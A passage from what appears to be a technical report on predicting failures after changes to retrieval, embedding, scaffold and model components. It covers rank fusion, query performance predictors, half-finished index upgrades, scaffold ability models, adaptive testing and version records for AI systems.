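The random samples suggest that counting retrieval flips misses most of the answers that went from right to wrong. With BGE, this happened to 9 of 143 sampled questions for which both retrievers had found a relevant passage. If that rate holds for all 6,341 such questions, about 400 of them went from right to wrong, compared with 24 of the flipped questions. The same calculation gives about 460 for SPLADE and 80 for E5. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, and some wrong answers also became right with the new passages. Still, an owner who wants to predict wrong answers should check the answers directly.

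HotpotQA questions often need more than one relevant passage, which may explain some of these losses. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to be among the first ten, BM25 succeeded on 2,432 queries, compared with 6,484 when one passage was enough. The replacements lost 12.3% to 17.3% of BM25's successes under the stricter rule, compared with 1.9% to 2.4% under the looser one. Both calculations used the same rankings, so the difference comes entirely from the grading rule.

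### Combining the old and new rankings

An owner can reduce the flips by keeping the old retriever and merging the two rankings. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common method, gives each passage the score

score = sum over the two rankings of 1 / (60 + rank)

A passage ranked tenth in both rankings scores 2/70 (0.029), so it ranks above a passage that is first in one ranking and missing from the other, which scores 1/61 (0.016). With ten passages per query on Natural Questions, fusion cut E5's broken queries from 63 to 12. But the net gain over BM25 fell from 1,359 queries to 997, probably because fusion also pushed out good passages that only E5 had found. On HotpotQA, broken queries fell from 156 to 31 and the net gain rose from 589 to 645.

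Fusion also makes BM25's old failure records better at predicting which questions the new system will fail on. On Natural Questions, their AUROC is 0.70 for E5 alone and 0.80 for the merged ranking, although the merged system fails more often. Another option is to give the model all ten results from each retriever. This keeps every passage BM25 found, but the model then has to read up to 20 passages, which takes more compute and could still change its answers.

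### Search predictors on neural retrievers

Researchers designed the clarity score and most later query performance predictors for keyword search. Some use only the query, for example by checking how rare its words are. Others use the results, for example by measuring how much the scores of the top documents vary.

*Query Performance Prediction for Neural IR* (Faggioli, Formal and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 of these predictors on seven keyword retrievers and seven neural ones. On the 43 queries from the Deep Learning '19 collection, the average correlation between predicted and actual quality was 0.38 for keyword retrievers and 0.13 for neural ones. On Robust '04, which has 249 queries, the predictors that use only the query averaged 0.26 for keyword retrievers and 0.06 for neural ones, while those that use the search results did about equally well on both, at 0.32 to 0.35. The collections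 also differ in how the retrievers themselves compared, since the neural ones were no better overall than keyword search on Robust '04.

Training a predictor on the new retriever didn't always help. Faggioli and colleagues trained BERT-QPP, a predictor based on a small language model, separately for each retriever. On Deep Learning '19, its two versions had correlations of 0.38 and 0.35 for BM25, but −0.08 and 0.01 for the neural retriever ColBERTv2. This is possibly because the neural retrievers had been trained on the same collection of queries as BERT-QPP, so the retrievers' results on those queries may not have been typical.

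Changing what the predictor measures was more successful. Some predictors check how similar the top documents are to each other, since good results tend to be about the same thing. In *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction*, Vlachou and Macdonald (2023) adapted these predictors to compare the retriever's own embeddings instead of the documents' words. This improved accuracy by up to 92% for one neural retriever and 188% for another, though relative gains like these can look large when the original correlation is low. In a follow-up, Faggioli, Formal and colleagues (2023) adapted older predictors in a similar way, and the adapted versions beat the best existing predictors in various set-ups.

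*Revisiting Query Variants* (2025) reports that the usual predictors based on retrieval scores still tend to do poorly on neural retrievers. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) compares several retrievers on the Robust collection. A predictor based on BM25's matching scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the quality of BM25's results, 0.28 with SPLADE's and 0.19 with ColBERT's. Another, which repeats the search with extra words and checks whether the results stay the same, did slightly better on SPLADE (0.44) than on BM25 (0.39).

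However, the correlations depended more on the collection than on the retriever. Chifu and colleagues found that differences between collections accounted for about 41% of the variation, and differences between retrievers for about 2.5%. The 2.5% figure may understate the effect of a new retriever, because some predictors improved and others got worse, and these changes partly cancel out. Even so, the result fits the pattern from language models, where predictors often carried over to a new system better than to a new kind of question.

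The owner of a system that writes answers needs to predict more than search quality. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore treats the usefulness of the retrieved documents and the quality of the final answer as separate prediction targets. One signal it proposes is how improbable the retrieved text is under the language model, given the query.

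### Mixing old and new embeddings

A retriever that compares embeddings needs the same embedding model for the query and the stored passages. If the owner upgrades that model, the old vectors can no longer be meaningfully compared with those of new queries, even when both versions produce vectors of the same length.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested an upgrade that stops halfway. They wrote 48 artificial histories for an agent to remember, each with 160 questions, and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them in advance. They then upgraded the embedding model from BGE-large 1.0 to 1.5. The table gives averages for two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

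| Index | Answer accuracy | Share of needed evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| All old vectors | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Half old, half new | 47.5% | 52.1% |
| All new vectors | 54.5% | 60.0% |

The full upgrade raised accuracy by 11.90 points, but the half-finished one raised it by only 4.96. Both versions of the embedding model produce 1,024 numbers per passage, so the database accepted the mixture without an error message. An owner who tracked only average accuracy would have seen an improvement. A failure predictor that reads only the question would probably miss the problem too, because the chance of finding an answer depends partly on which version processed the stored evidence.

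The exact loss applies to one pair of embedding models and a simple search method. Goyal and Ray advise building a complete second index before switching to it. If the change has to be gradual, the owner should keep the old and new vectors separate. Rebuilding cost about $0.013 per case in their tests.

Accuracy can also change when a model uses notes that a different model wrote for later use. Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama's was 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes. The two changes average close to zero, so a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the notes transfer well. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to information that the writer left out or damaged, and about 81% of the loss with document search to retrieval. A predictor that examines only how the model reads its evidence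 would therefore miss the source of most of these failures.

### Changing the scaffold

A scaffold can make a large difference to a coding agent's success rate, as the results for Devstral-2 showed. To predict results for new combinations, Ge and colleagues add the model's ability to the scaffold's:

P(success) = sigmoid(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Suppose model A has a total ability of 1.5 in scaffold X, and model B has total abilities of 0.7 in X and −0.1 in scaffold Y. Moving B from X to Y lowers its ability by 0.8, so the formula predicts an ability of 0.7 for A in Y, which nobody has tested. On a task of difficulty 0.7, moving A from X to Y would lower its chance of success from 69% to 50%.

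Ge and colleagues tested whether predictions hold for new combinations of model and scaffold. They withheld all the results of some agents from the training data, which still included each agent's model and scaffold in other combinations.

| Benchmark | Task's average success rate | Model plus scaffold | Fitted to all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

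The figures are AUROCs. The baseline in the first column predicts the same success rate for every agent on a given task, and the last column is again an upper bound.

The improvement over the baseline comes almost entirely from telling strong agents from weak ones. For any single agent, the formula ranks tasks by difficulty alone, and ranking them by average success rate gives nearly the same order. The ability estimate would therefore give an owner with one agent better probabilities but would hardly improve the ranking.

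If the formula is right, the owner only has to recalibrate after a change of scaffold. Ge and colleagues found that adding the model's ability to the scaffold's worked almost as well as giving each combination its own ability score. This supports adding them, but it doesn't test whether a scaffold changes which tasks fail, because both methods summarise each agent in one number. A new code-search tool, for example, might help mainly with large projects.

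The method can't make predictions for a new scaffold or a new model until it appears in the training data. It also can't handle an agent that combines several models. Ge and colleagues warn that the addition may stop working as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

### Choosing test tasks for a new agent

The predicted ability can serve as a starting point for testing a new combination. Ge and colleagues used adaptive testing, a method from school exams that chooses each question according to the answers so far:

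1. Start with the ability that the formula predicts for the new agent.
2. Choose the task with the largest value of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. This value is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.09 when p is 90%, so the method prefers tasks that could go either way.
3. Run the agent on that task, update the ability estimate and repeat.

A test on SWE-bench Verified used 30 combinations left out of the training data. Before any runs, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a true 50% chance of success into a prediction of 69% or 31%. Without this starting estimate, it took about ten randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy, and after about 40 tasks all the methods were roughly equal. At 70 cents to a dollar per task, the starting estimate saves around $10, so it matters more when each test is expensive.

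Adaptive testing is poor at detecting changes in the pattern of failures. It estimates only one number, and it avoids the tasks that the agent should almost certainly pass or fail, where a surprising result would be most informative. An owner who changes the scaffold should therefore also run a random sample of tasks.

### Unannounced updates and version records

Owners don't always know that a component has changed. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software agents and surveyed another 80 for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). They use the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for cases in which a provider's model update changes an agent's behaviour even though the team hasn't touched its code, prompts or tools. An update can also make old workarounds harmful. One participant described rules that had helped a weaker model but held back its stronger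 replacement.

Random variation makes such changes hard to recognise. Another participant ran the same model and scaffold twice, got different scores, and couldn't tell whether a failure came from chance or from the scaffold's design. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. The interviews show that experienced teams can't rule out silent updates, but not how often those updates cause trouble.

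Silent updates are another reason to record more than the model's name with each label. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite an earlier test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A predictor calibrated at the start would have predicted that 16% of answers would be wrong, but by the end 49% were. A predictor calibrated on equal numbers of labels from both dates would have predicted a failure rate of about 33%, which was wrong for both versions.

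Ordinary software projects use a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package that the program needs. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need something similar for the whole configuration, because no tool currently checks that an index matches its embedding model or that a prompt suits the model that receives it. For failure prediction, a useful record would include the following:

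| Component | What to store with each outcome label |
|---|---|
| Language model | Exact version name, date and time of the run, sampling settings |
| Instructions and scaffold | Saved version of the prompts, tool descriptions and code |
| Retriever and index | Search settings, embedding model, how documents were split, version of the documents |
| Tools | Software versions and the responses that the agent received |
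| Grader | Version of the tests, answer key or judge, and the agent's full output |

Some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed already save prompts and other instructions alongside their code. Keeping the agent's full output is also worthwhile, because the owner can then regrade old runs when the grader changes, without paying for new ones.

A provider may change a model without changing its name, so the owner also needs to rerun a fixed set of tasks from time to time. A set of 100 tasks would easily reveal a fall from 84% to 51%, but would usually miss a 5-point fall. Once a rerun reveals a change, the run dates show which labels came before it.

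Finding the cause of a failure can take longer. *Configuring RAG Systems* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 654 configuration problems in ten open-source systems that combine search with a language model. A third of the problems appeared at a different stage from their cause, so a bad answer might come from a mistake in building the index. If several components have changed, the owner can restore the old versions one at a time and rerun the failed tasks and some that passed. This works for a retriever or scaffold that the owner has kept, but not for a hosted model that the provider has withdrawn.
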